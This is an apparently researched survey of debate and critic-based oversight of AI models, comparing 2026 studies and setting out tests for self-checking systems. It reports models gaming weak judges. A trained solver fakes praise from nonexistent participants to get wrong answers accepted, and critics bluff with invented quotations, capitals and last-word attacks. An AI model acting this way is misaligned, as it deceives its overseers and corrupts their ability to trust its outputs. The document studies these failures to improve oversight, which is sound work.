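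Stability is the main limit on the method. If the prover's only practical argument is too unstable, the protocol rejects it even when it is true, because the protocol cannot distinguish it from a false argument of the same kind. Less stable arguments also require more training debates. The number needed to produce a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. With five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates for a ρ of 4 and 100,000 for a ρ of 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that computer-checked proofs could handle the mathematical parts of an argument, leaving debate for claims that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

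The guarantee also covers average rewards, not every individual verdict, and it does not correct systematic errors in human judgement. A revision in July 2026 changed the definition of stability after three researchers, who joined as co-authors, found and fixed a mistake in the main theorem.

It is also unclear whether models can learn the strategies that the theory describes. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models as provers and estimators on questions about long passages, and found no clear improvement in either role. In a sample debate, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can learn, and do not consider it a refutation of the theory. Because the models were small and the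 debates short, lack of ability is also a plausible explanation. Guan and Hou did not test tangled arguments.

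## Experiments that compare more helpers with a critic or an opponent

A developer who does not trust a model's answers can add helpers that share its goal, a critic that checks its work, or an opponent that gains when the work fails. Four studies from 2026 compare some of these options. They all use programming, logic or mathematics problems with known answers, so the researchers could count the mistakes a judge missed.

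### A critic that was free to agree

Elasky and colleagues tested three of their five pairs of a strong model and a weaker judge on 976 programming problems, and the other two on the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a model has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The strong model proposed an answer, and the judge read one of four things:

- the answer only
- the answer and two rounds of argument for it by the proposer
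- the answer and one critique, in which a second copy of the strong model agreed or disagreed with it
- the answer, the critique and two rounds of speeches by both copies

The researchers avoided plain accuracy because it flatters a judge that accepts everything. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", they calculated

F1 = 2h / (2h + f + m)

where h is the number of times the judge rightly gave that verdict, f is the number of times it wrongly gave it, and m is the number of times it wrongly withheld it. The average of the two results is called macro-F1. If 75% of answers are right, a judge that accepts them all has an accuracy of 75% but a macro-F1 of only about 43%.

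The table gives the macro-F1 scores from the researchers' own summary, *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026).

| Strong model and judge | Task | Answer only | Answer and defence | Answer and critique | Full exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Grids | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
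| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |

The full exchange raised the judge's score by 14.0 points for the Gemini and larger Qwen pairs and by 15.7 for the Opus pair, compared with a one-sided defence. The changes for the other two pairs, 1.4 and −0.2 points, were not significant, but the experiment could have missed a gain of less than about 3 to 5 points. The full exchange had no measurable advantage over a single critique.

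The critic mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. One programming task was to build a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number. The proposed program treated any total of at least n as possible, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge retraced the examples in the problem statement and one trivial case, then accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge made up its own test with three nodes, where the total must be at least 5 but the program treated 3 as possible.

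A reader objected that macro-F1 could favour the critic simply because judges who hear both sides give more balanced verdicts. The researchers replied that random verdicts with the same balance would account for only about one point of the larger Qwen pair's gain. Plain accuracy also rose, by 10.8 points for Gemini, 10.9 for Opus and 7.6 for the larger Qwen pair.

### A second advocate or a better judge

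Adding a critic also adds text and computation, so any additional helper might have done as well. Elasky and colleagues tested this on the programming problems by adding a second advocate, which wrote and defended its own answer without seeing the first advocate's. The judge assessed both answers.

For the larger Qwen pair, the second advocate raised the judge's score from 69.5 to 71.7, which was not a significant change and left it far below the 83.3 of the full exchange. This makes sense because an advocate who defends a different answer does not check how the first advocate read the evidence. For the smaller pair, the score fell significantly, from 69.4 to 63.8, but the critic had not helped that pair either, so there was no improvement for a second advocate to match.

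Upgrading the judge was much more effective. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced Qwen3.5-35B, the judge's score with a one-sided defence rose from 69.2 to 80.5, while its score with the full exchange barely changed. The critic's advantage therefore shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. Simpler instructions also improved the smaller judge's score with a one-sided defence, which reduced the critic's advantage to 7.3 points. With both changes, the advantage was only 1.9 points, which could have been due to chance.

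This suggests that the critic helped largely by giving a weak judge a stronger model's opinion. In the three pairs that improved, the judge's score ended within 3 points of the critic's own. Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges often just adopted the critic's view. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, the share of answers of a given kind that it classifies correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, so this comparison overstates how much the judge depended on them.

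Judges that did not benefit from a critic had a different problem. Claude Opus reviewed their correct verdicts and found that the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67 to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16 to 31% with one. In one debate, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when its input was 0. The judge wrongly replied that the program handled 0 as a special case, and it gave its verdict with 99% confidence.

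In mathematics, which the researchers added later, the critic improved on a one-sided defence for two of three pairs. For gpt-oss, however, the bare answer scored 75.0, the proposer's defence lowered the score to 68.2, and the full exchange raised it to 74.6. The critic therefore recovered most of the loss but did not improve on the bare answer.

These results do not measure the effect of opposed rewards, because the researchers did not train any model and their instructions called the exchange collaborative and told both participants that they could win together. A reader said the setup was more like a grader with extra steps than adversarial debate, and the researchers agreed that it was not adversarial. They had abandoned a design with two rival proposers because neither had a reason to engage with the other's answer. The study is good evidence that an independent check can help more than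 a second advocate, at least when the checker is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Eight votes that a solver learned to fool

Kenton and colleagues used opposed rewards in training. The solver, a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, was trained on competition mathematics. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge and was not trained. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the test problems. The solver started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

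In the baseline, the solver worked without a critic. The judge still voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. This reward did not depend on the true answers, so the baseline tested whether repeated judging alone could protect training. It could not, and as training continued, the solver's reward rose while its accuracy fell.

Averaging the eight votes made the reward steadier but did not remove the judge's systematic errors, because all eight votes shared them. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that adding judges with shared blind spots can make a system more likely to accept wrong answers.

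To follow the judge's decline, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and FN and TN are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that it rejects. In the following invented example, 150 of the 200 solutions are right both before and after the solver learns to fool the judge.

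| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted | 140 of 150 | 148 of 150 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 10 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Average reward | 0.75 | 0.965 |
| MCC | 0.73 | 0.20 |

The reward rises by more than a quarter although the solver has learned no mathematics. A developer without the true answers would see only the rising reward.

One of the solver's tricks was to write comments in the voices of other participants. It did this in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all by 60%. One problem asked in how many orders a secretary might type the remaining letters after lunch, given a pile that grows during the day. The solver assumed that the last letter always arrived after lunch and came first, and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary might have typed that letter before lunch, or it might arrive later in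 the afternoon. The solver then wrote that the judge found the logic clean and that an opponent named Bob could find no flaws. The judge accepted the answer, although this version of the experiment had no Bob.

The tricks also worked on new problems. When the researchers cut the training data to a fifth, a solver trained on the true answers lost much of its ability to earn reward on unfamiliar problems, while one trained on the judge's verdicts lost less. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes the same exploitable errors on many questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. Systematic errors would be expected to recur in this way, which means that training can reward the same trick on many problems.

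### Adding an opponent to the training

In the main alternative, a critic wrote a short response to each solution before the judge voted. The critic's reward was 1 minus the solver's. With the critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy remained near its peak instead of collapsing.

Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with the critic, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% for the baseline. A solver rewarded directly for true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that solver (2.1 of 4.7 points). Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak. Without known answers, a developer cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, and so cannot know to stop training there.

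The reward affected the critic's behavior more than its instructions did. Early in training, the critic instructed to confirm correct solutions often did so. By the end it rarely did, and behaved just like the critic with hostile instructions. Some of its objections were useful. In one case, the solver claimed a minimum value that no valid combination of numbers could produce, and the critic identified the error in fewer than 100 words. Other objections were quibbles about the wording of the problem, which sometimes won a few of the eight votes but seldom a majority.

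The reward also led solvers that were told to give wrong answers to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. This happened with or without a critic, so the critic was not the cause, but the solvers' later accuracy again held up better with one.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the critic's reward. To keep training stable with two roles, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. The solver therefore changed more slowly than in the baseline and could have taken longer to find the judge's weaknesses. A baseline trained at the same slower pace would show how much this mattered. Slower training does not obviously explain the higher peak, although that difference is small. The critic's results also combine four runs with different word limits or instructions, while the baseline's combine three runs with different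 random seeds, and only one run used true answers.

In preliminary runs, fixed critics, which did not learn alongside the solver, gave results similar to or worse than the baseline's. This is some evidence that the critic's training mattered and that not just any criticism would have been enough. But the trained critic could adapt to the solver and also had a different reward, so the runs do not show which difference mattered.

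Two less resource-intensive changes to the judging failed outright. When the judge had to choose the better of two solutions, the solver exploited the judge's errors faster than in the baseline. Requiring numbered steps lowered the solver's peak accuracy.

### Critics that won without finding a fault

The opponent had to work under tight restrictions. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped it from winning by length, but they also leave little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

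They then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic now relied mainly on bluffs, which easily swayed the judge. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and wrote in bold type and capitals.

Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable and raised the solver's accuracy almost to the level it reached with the standard judge and no reply. With the standard judge, a reply brought no advantage. The improvement with the weakened judge supports the idea that a false objection is easier to expose when someone has a reason to answer it. The replies were not models of honest argument either, since the solver also learned to use capital letters and accusations.

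Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, found even clearer evidence of critics exploiting the judge. They trained copies of Qwen3-30B as solver and critic on the harder problems in the MATH dataset, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The solver became more accurate than one trained without a critic, but less accurate than one trained on the true answers.

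Meanwhile, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the four-turn version, it sometimes first called the solution correct, then attacked it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. A stronger judge showed the same trend, but later, and with that judge the versions with and without a critic reached similar accuracy.

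A solver can improve while the judge is getting worse, probably because the training compared eight attempts at the same problem and reinforced those that scored above their average. Suppose four attempts are right and four are wrong, and the judge accepts 85% of right solutions and 60% of wrong ones. The average reward is 0.725, so right solutions score on average 0.125 above it and wrong ones 0.125 below. If a harsh critic cuts the acceptance rates to 30% and 5%, the average reward falls to 0.175, but the differences are still 0.125. The training therefore favours right answers as strongly as before, although the judge now rejects most of them.

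A judge in this state can still train a solver, but its verdicts would be a poor guide to whether a particular answer is safe to use. It would reject nearly every design from the engineer with the bridge, sound or not. Wells and colleagues say this happens because the critic is rewarded for rejection and never for honesty, and because it has the last word. They suggest penalizing objections that the solver can show to be false, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time.

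Giving the critic the last word cannot fully explain the result, because the critic also spoke last in the main version of Kenton and colleagues' experiment, where the judge remained reliable. That experiment had strict word limits, a more capable judge and harder problems. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the solver in Wells and colleagues' experiment could already do most of its task, which left less to learn. Wells and colleagues present their results as an illustration because they used a single random seed and tuned the debate instructions more than the baseline's. They also did not compare the trained critic with an untrained one.

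### When harsher critiques add little

Gould, Martin and colleagues made that comparison without training any model. In Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026), they used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge, usually Qwen3.6-35B, scored every pair of solution and critique. Choosing the highest-scoring of several solutions imitates a solver trained to win, and choosing the critique that leads to the lowest score imitates a critic rewarded for getting solutions rejected.

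The 28 questions in the main experiment were programming problems, grid puzzles, and proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. On the programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy, because the highest-scoring solutions were often wrong. Adding a critic told to attack the solutions prevented this drop, but choosing the most damaging of ten critiques made almost no further difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks.

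On programming and grid puzzles, debate helped the solver more than an equal number of extra thinking tokens did, so longer text alone does not explain the critic's benefit on those tasks. On Lean proofs, the extra tokens helped more than debate. Letting the solver reply to the critic also improved results on programming and grid puzzles but worsened them on Lean proofs.

A follow-up tested two uses of additional critiques separately. Averaging the judge's scores over many critiques had a large effect. Selecting the most hostile of the same number of critiques had very little effect, except on programming problems where the solver could reply. Averaging is a form of redundancy, so in this experiment the additional critiques contributed more by cancelling out scattered errors than by yielding a more damaging critique.

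Gould and colleagues accept that a critic's incentive may help. Their estimates became noisier as they selected more strongly, so they could have missed a small benefit. The effect also depended on whether the critic could find a fault. On five of ten programming problems, the most damaging critiques contained numerical counterexamples that weaker ones lacked, and choosing them improved accuracy. On another problem, no critique contained a working counterexample, and selection made the result worse.

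A counterexample can persuade a judge even when it contains an error. One program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. In the winning critique, the critic tested the formula on a network with a centre and two ends, and objected that it gave 6 when the right answer was 4. The formula was wrong, but the right answer is 5, because the first end takes one step to reach and the other takes four more on average. The judge had given the program a 59% chance of being correct after a weaker critique, and gave it 0% after this one. The critic received full marks, although the judge had evidently not checked the calculation.

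In *RLAC*, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to pick out one statement that was likely to be wrong, for instance in a biography of Michael Jackson. A separate validator then tested that statement, so the critic could not win by sounding confident. Critics that kept learning were more effective than fixed ones, which agrees with Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs.

Selection may therefore have had a weak effect in Gould and colleagues' study because it was limited to 50 prepared solutions. Choosing among them can favour a solution with a flaw that a fixed critic happens to miss, but it cannot teach the solver a trick that works on every later question. Long training can teach such a trick, and a critic that learns at the same time has a chance to respond to it.

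### The missing comparison

The four studies change several things at once when they introduce a critic.

| Study | Was the critic trained? | When does the critic gain? | Comparison without a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasky and colleagues | No | Never | One or two advocates |
| Kenton and colleagues | Yes | When the judge rejects the answer | Solver alone, with eight votes |
| Wells and colleagues | Yes | When the judge rejects the answer | Solver alone |
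| Gould and colleagues | No, but selected from samples | When the judge's score falls | Solver alone, or with more thinking |

A trained opponent adds a second reading of the answer, more computation and practice at criticism, and it is rewarded for rejecting answers. A critic trained to give accurate verdicts would add the same things without the reward for rejection. None of the four studies trained a solver alongside such a critic, so none can show whether opposition achieves more than a well-trained independent check.

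Kenton and colleagues came closest in a side experiment that used the true answers to train critics against a fixed solver. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well. Another, rewarded when the judge reached the correct verdict, improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy or hard to change. Because the solver was fixed, the experiment could not test whether either critic would have kept it from learning to fool the judge.

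The missing experiment would train the same solver against the same judge, once with a critic rewarded for accuracy and once with an opponent, using equal learning rates, word limits and amounts of computation. A further version would replace the critic with additional judges from other model families, using the same amount of computation. Only the critic rewarded for accuracy needs known answers, so the researchers would also have to vary the number of known answers to find out how many that critic needs to match the opponent.

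## Testing which of the two a system has, and combining them

That experiment would show what an opposed reward adds in general. To judge one particular "self-checking" system, a developer or buyer can take five smaller steps:

1. Find out what earns each component its reward, what each one sees and who decides the outcome.
2. Plant known errors, both scattered and systematic, and count how many the system detects and how often it objects to sound work.
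3. Replace the critic with another copy of the model that wrote the answers, at equal computing cost, and see whether detection falls.
4. Compare the critic's verdicts with those of the judge working alone.
5. Give the judge both true and false objections, and see whether it checks them.

Only step 1 can establish whether a system contains opposition. The other steps measure how well its checking works, and a component can fail all of them and still be an opponent.

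### Reading the design

A design's training records, instructions and code should be enough to answer the three questions that classify it. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies similar criteria to AI judges that gather evidence: what a component checks, what result the check produces, and where the system uses that result. Role names, extra model calls and voting do not count as checking on their own. In the systems surveyed, a named role could be anything from a line of instructions describing a persona to a fixed rule in code or a component with its own tools.

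The engineer can quickly test whether the system uses a critic's results by inserting a correct objection by hand. Suppose she writes that 40 tonnes is the load per lane, in place of the critic's text. If the verdict is still "safe", a better critic will probably not help.

Companies often do not publish the rewards they use in training, and a system's behaviour is only weak evidence of them. A critic that objects to nearly every sound answer may have been rewarded for rejection, but it may instead have hostile instructions or lack skill.

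### Planting errors

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* offers a good model for step 2. The researchers took 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and had language models insert 357 errors at three levels of severity. The errors involved citations, numbers, mathematics or general consistency. One altered abstract, for example, mentioned 140 dwarf galaxies instead of the 14 the paper analysed. The reviewing systems also read an unaltered copy of each paper, which revealed their false alarms.

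The table gives some of the results for astrophysics. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, combines models from three companies with programs that check calculations.

| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Share of objections to clean copies that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence instruction | 60.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5, 471-word instructions | 68.9% | 17.1% |
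| GPT-5.5, 5,946-word instructions | 61.3% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence instruction | 11.9% | 7.0% |

With the 471-word instructions, GPT-5.5 found about as many errors as Skepthical, so the two would have looked equal if only detection had been measured. But the share of objections that were false was six times as large for GPT-5.5.

Skepthical's clearest advantage came from having to retrieve the papers a manuscript cited. It found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, and no other reviewer found more than 28.9%. The coding agent Claude Code could have retrieved the same papers but never did, so a tester should check what components actually read as well as what they could have read. Retrieval brought no clear advantage on machine-learning papers, where the models seemed to have learned more of the literature.

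The share of a reviewer's objections that are false can rise even when the number of false objections falls. On machine-learning papers, longer instructions reduced GPT-5.5's false objections from 12 to 9, but its total objections fell from 131 to 69, so the false share rose from 9% to 13%. Reporting false objections per sound paper avoids this problem. False objections are also harder to identify than detections. The AI judges in the astrophysics test agreed closely on whether a reviewer had found a planted error (correlations of about 0.9), because they had a list of the errors. They agreed much less on whether a general objection to a clean copy was false (0.32 to 0.58), because real papers contain unlisted errors.

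This benchmark sorts errors by subject and severity but does not separate scattered errors from systematic ones. A tester can do that by giving the answering model problems with known solutions, collecting its mistakes, and using Tan and colleagues' repeated-sampling test to identify the systematic ones, which recur in every sample. Using the model's own mistakes matters because an editor may plant errors that the model would never make and would easily notice.

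A system that finds scattered errors but misses systematic ones is probably relying on redundancy. If it also finds systematic errors, some component must be processing the evidence differently or checking it more closely. The comparison can mislead if the systematic errors come from harder problems, so the test should use equally difficult problems for both kinds of error.

Systematic errors can also go unnoticed where components agree. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) compared two methods of producing a figure for each of 48 reports on forecasts of electricity demand in Singapore. The methods gave different figures for only five reports, and both were wrong each time. Checking those five was enough to prove that the methods were equally accurate. But both methods were also wrong on 35 of the 43 reports where they agreed. A tester who checked only the disagreements would not have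 learned that each method was right on just eight reports.

### Excessive criticism

*More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats missed problems and unjustified criticism as separate risks. It compares three systems on 271 AI papers. The first, E3, searches for problems. The second is a version of E3 that uses about three times as much computation on the same kind of search. The third, EquiReview-R, uses about as much computation as the second, but checks each existing criticism against the paper before looking for missing ones.

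| System | Papers with a serious omission | Papers with serious unjustified criticism |
|---|---|---|
| E3 | 14.4% | 15.5% |
| E3 with more computation | 13.7% | 17.3% |
| EquiReview-R | 12.5% | 8.1% |

In a further test with inserted problems and matching clean passages, E3 with more computation found 96.7% of the problems and EquiReview-R found 95.8%. But E3 raised false concerns about 10.8% of the clean passages, compared with 3.3% for EquiReview-R. A test that counted only detections would have favoured E3 despite its higher rate of false concerns.

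None of these systems rewarded rejecting papers, so excessive criticism can occur without opposition. The exact percentages depend on AI judges that all came from one model family and agreed only moderately on which problems were serious.

Having one component look for errors and another confirm them can limit the damage. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a system called OSVerify, in which one agent proposes as many errors as it can and another classifies each as unreal, minor or substantial. An opponent could fill the first role and an independent check could fill the second, so that the opponent could be very suspicious without deciding the outcome.

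### Replacing the critic with a copy

In step 3, the copy should have the same files, computation and judge as the critic it replaces. If the critic is a specially trained copy of the answering model, the replacement is a copy without that training.

If detection stays the same, the benefit probably came from a second reading or the extra computation. If detection drops mainly for systematic errors, the critic supplies something the answering model lacks. This could be different knowledge, practice at criticism or an incentive learned in training, and the replacement alone cannot distinguish between these.

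A copy of a model will probably struggle to catch the model's errors. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models answer questions about medical images and then check the answers in a fresh session. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of wrong answers. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it had produced the answer itself, after allowing for how lenient each checker was and how easy each model's errors were to accept. Solving the question again without seeing the answer did not help much, because the new solution repeated the error or was compatible with it in 79.0% of cases.

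But a copy's performance also depends on how it checks. Jin and colleagues developed a procedure in which the model identifies a visible detail that would distinguish the answer from a rival one. A fresh session examines that detail without seeing either answer, and the model then decides which answer the observation supports. This procedure wrongly accepted answers 14.6 percentage points less often than the best method that only hid the answer. A copy with poor instructions would therefore make the original critic look better than it is.

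It is just as important to compare systems at equal cost. Skepthical costs $2.41 per paper, while a single model with the same detailed instructions costs an average of $0.55, so the same money would buy four separate reviews. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* acknowledges that it did not test an equally expensive group of models from one company, and therefore cannot attribute Skepthical's results to Skepthical's design alone.

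### Comparing the critic with the judge

For step 4, the judge and the critic separately classify the same answers as right or wrong. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only where it classified answers more accurately than the judge. A more accurate critic may still add little if it is right about the same answers as the judge, so the tester should also count the answers that only the critic classifies correctly.

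*ProofPatch* (2026) illustrates the problem of overlap. An AI judge decided whether mathematical statements written for a computer matched their ordinary-language versions. Adding evidence from formal checks to the judge's instructions barely changed its accuracy, which went from 84.5% to 84.0%, because the judge already flagged most of the faults that the evidence revealed. Using the evidence as a veto instead changed seven verdicts, five of them for the better.

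A critic's score on ordinary questions is a poor predictor of its value as a critic. Bui and Mai tested two models that each answered 803 of the same 1,000 questions correctly. Both then reviewed a third model's answers, of which 786 were right. One reviewer corrected 98 wrong answers but made 122 right answers wrong, reducing the total to 762. The other corrected 93 and made only 66 wrong, raising the total to 813. When a critic can change answers, the tester should count these two kinds of change separately.

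The choice of grader can reverse the result. In *RAudit* (2026), criticism appeared to help Claude 3.5 Sonnet when GPT-4o graded its revisions, with corrections outnumbering spoiled answers by 30. When GPT-5.2 graded the same cases, spoiled answers outnumbered corrections by 11. It is therefore safer to check revisions against known answers than to rely on another model's grades.

### Testing whether the judge checks objections

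*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a critique as a claim plus something a verifier can use to evaluate it, such as a counterexample or a failing test. This suggests a simple way to carry out step 5. For each true objection, the tester writes a false one in the same tone. In the bridge example, both objections quote the table as "per lane", but in one version of the file the table reads "whole bridge". A judge that checks will uphold only the true objection, one that repeats the critic will uphold both, and one that ignores criticism will reject both.

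The judge's written reasoning is less reliable evidence, because an objection can appear there without having affected the verdict. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before deciding, and often gave a one-sided verdict despite the counterevidence they had just listed.

Transcripts can show whether the participants engage with each other. *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026) labels each of a critic's demands as answered, conceded, partly addressed or dropped. If the proposer drops most of them without losing, the judge is probably not making the proposer answer the critic. These labels do not show who is right, because a proposer can answer every demand with false claims.

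### One hundred invented answers

An invented example shows how a vote and a critic can complement each other. A model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong, 12 through scattered errors and 8 through systematic ones. A vote among repeated samples corrects 10 of the scattered errors and spoils no right answers. A critic then challenges some of the voted answers, and a judge rejects those the critic challenges successfully.

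| Stage | Right answers accepted | Scattered errors accepted | Systematic errors accepted | Answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 80 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| After the vote | 90 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| After the critic | 86 | 1 | 3 | 10 |

The critic exposes one of the two remaining scattered errors and five of the eight systematic ones, leaving four wrong answers. But the judge also rejects four of the 90 right answers, so 86 remain usable. Accuracy among the accepted answers rises from 90% to about 96%.

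If nobody re-examines the rejected answers, the critic is worth using only if accepting a wrong answer does more than two-thirds (4/6) as much harm as losing a right one. That condition clearly holds for bridge designs but may not hold for suggested email subject lines. If an engineer can correctly resolve the ten rejected cases, 96 answers end up right.

Neither method does as well alone. The vote corrects 10 of the 12 scattered errors and none of the 8 systematic ones, leaving 10. Without the vote, a critic that exposed the same shares of each type would find 6 of the scattered errors and 5 of the systematic ones, leaving 9. Either method could look better, depending on the mix of scattered and systematic errors in the test.

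The critic also becomes less useful as errors become rarer. If only ten of 1,000 answers were wrong, a critic with the same overall rates would expose six of them and cause the judge to reject 44 right answers. A real test would need many more than eight systematic errors, since finding five of eight is compatible with a true detection rate from about 25% to 90%.

### Which errors each method can reach

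The table compares the methods by type of error. Routing may make a model more accurate in general, but it does not specifically address any of these errors.

| Type of error | Averaging | Voting | Routing | Independent check | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varies between samples | Reduces it | Removes it if the right answer is most common | No direct effect | Catches some cases | Catches some cases, often at higher cost |
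| Recurs in one model but not others | Reduces it if other models join | Removes it if other models outvote it | No direct effect | Can catch it with a different model, tool or procedure | Can catch it if the opponent is able to find it |
| Recurs in all available models | Leaves it | Leaves it | No direct effect | Usually needs outside evidence | Usually needs outside evidence |
| Judge's weakness that training exploits | May delay the damage | May delay the damage | No direct effect | Can help; not yet compared with opposition | Can help, but the opponent may exploit the judge too |
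| Rejection of a right answer | Does not reject answers, but can blur a good one | Can outvote a right answer | No direct effect | Causes some false alarms | Can cause many unless false objections are costly |

### When redundancy is enough

Redundancy alone is the right choice when errors are mostly scattered, a program can combine the outputs, and the combined result is usually right. If a sensor on the bridge gives noisy but unbiased readings, the engineer should average them, since there is no argument for an opponent to attack. Redundancy also suits cases where a component stops working and a spare can take over.

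Redundancy may be safer than opposition when no judge can reliably evaluate objections, because an opponent would then learn to win by persuasion. When wrongly rejecting a correct answer is worse than missing an error, even a fairly accurate critic may do more harm than good.

Checking can also be harmful when there is nothing to replace a rejected answer. In one experiment in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, a software agent resolved 32.5% of programming issues with one attempt at each. When a model filtered out attempts it flagged as likely wrong, the rate fell to 25.1% because the filter discarded some correct solutions. Filtering became useful once the agent made several attempts at each issue.

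### Several votes inside a debate

A debate can combine opposition with redundancy by sampling the judge several times, as Kenton and colleagues did with eight votes. The critic could point out an error that the judge would consistently miss, while the repeated votes could average out errors that appear in only some of the judge's verdicts.

Suppose a judge accepts an unsafe bridge design 70% of the time without criticism, but only 30% of the time after the critic quotes the words "per lane". A majority of nine independent votes would accept the design 90% of the time without the objection and 10% of the time with it. The objection changes which verdict is more likely, and voting makes that verdict more likely still. Voting also amplifies the effect of a successful false objection. If one leads the judge to reject a sound design 60% of the time, a majority of nine would reject it 73% of the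 time. Kenton and colleagues used the share of votes as the reward instead of a majority verdict, which reduces random variation without this amplification.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* considers systems that generate many candidate answers and pick one that a judge accepts. It shows that extra votes lower the share of accepted answers that are right exactly when they increase the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. On MATH-500, replacing one vote with a majority of nine, each from a randomly chosen AI judge, multiplied the acceptance rate by 1.05 for wrong answers and 1.03 for right ones. The extra votes were practically useless because a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight available judges.

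On GPQA, the same change made judges accept wrong answers 0.75 times as often and right answers 1.07 times as often. With 64 candidate answers per question, the system chose a right answer 4.8 percentage points more often. These judges worked without a critic. Developers can test whether a critic's objections make additional votes worth collecting by running the same comparison on planted errors with and without a critic.
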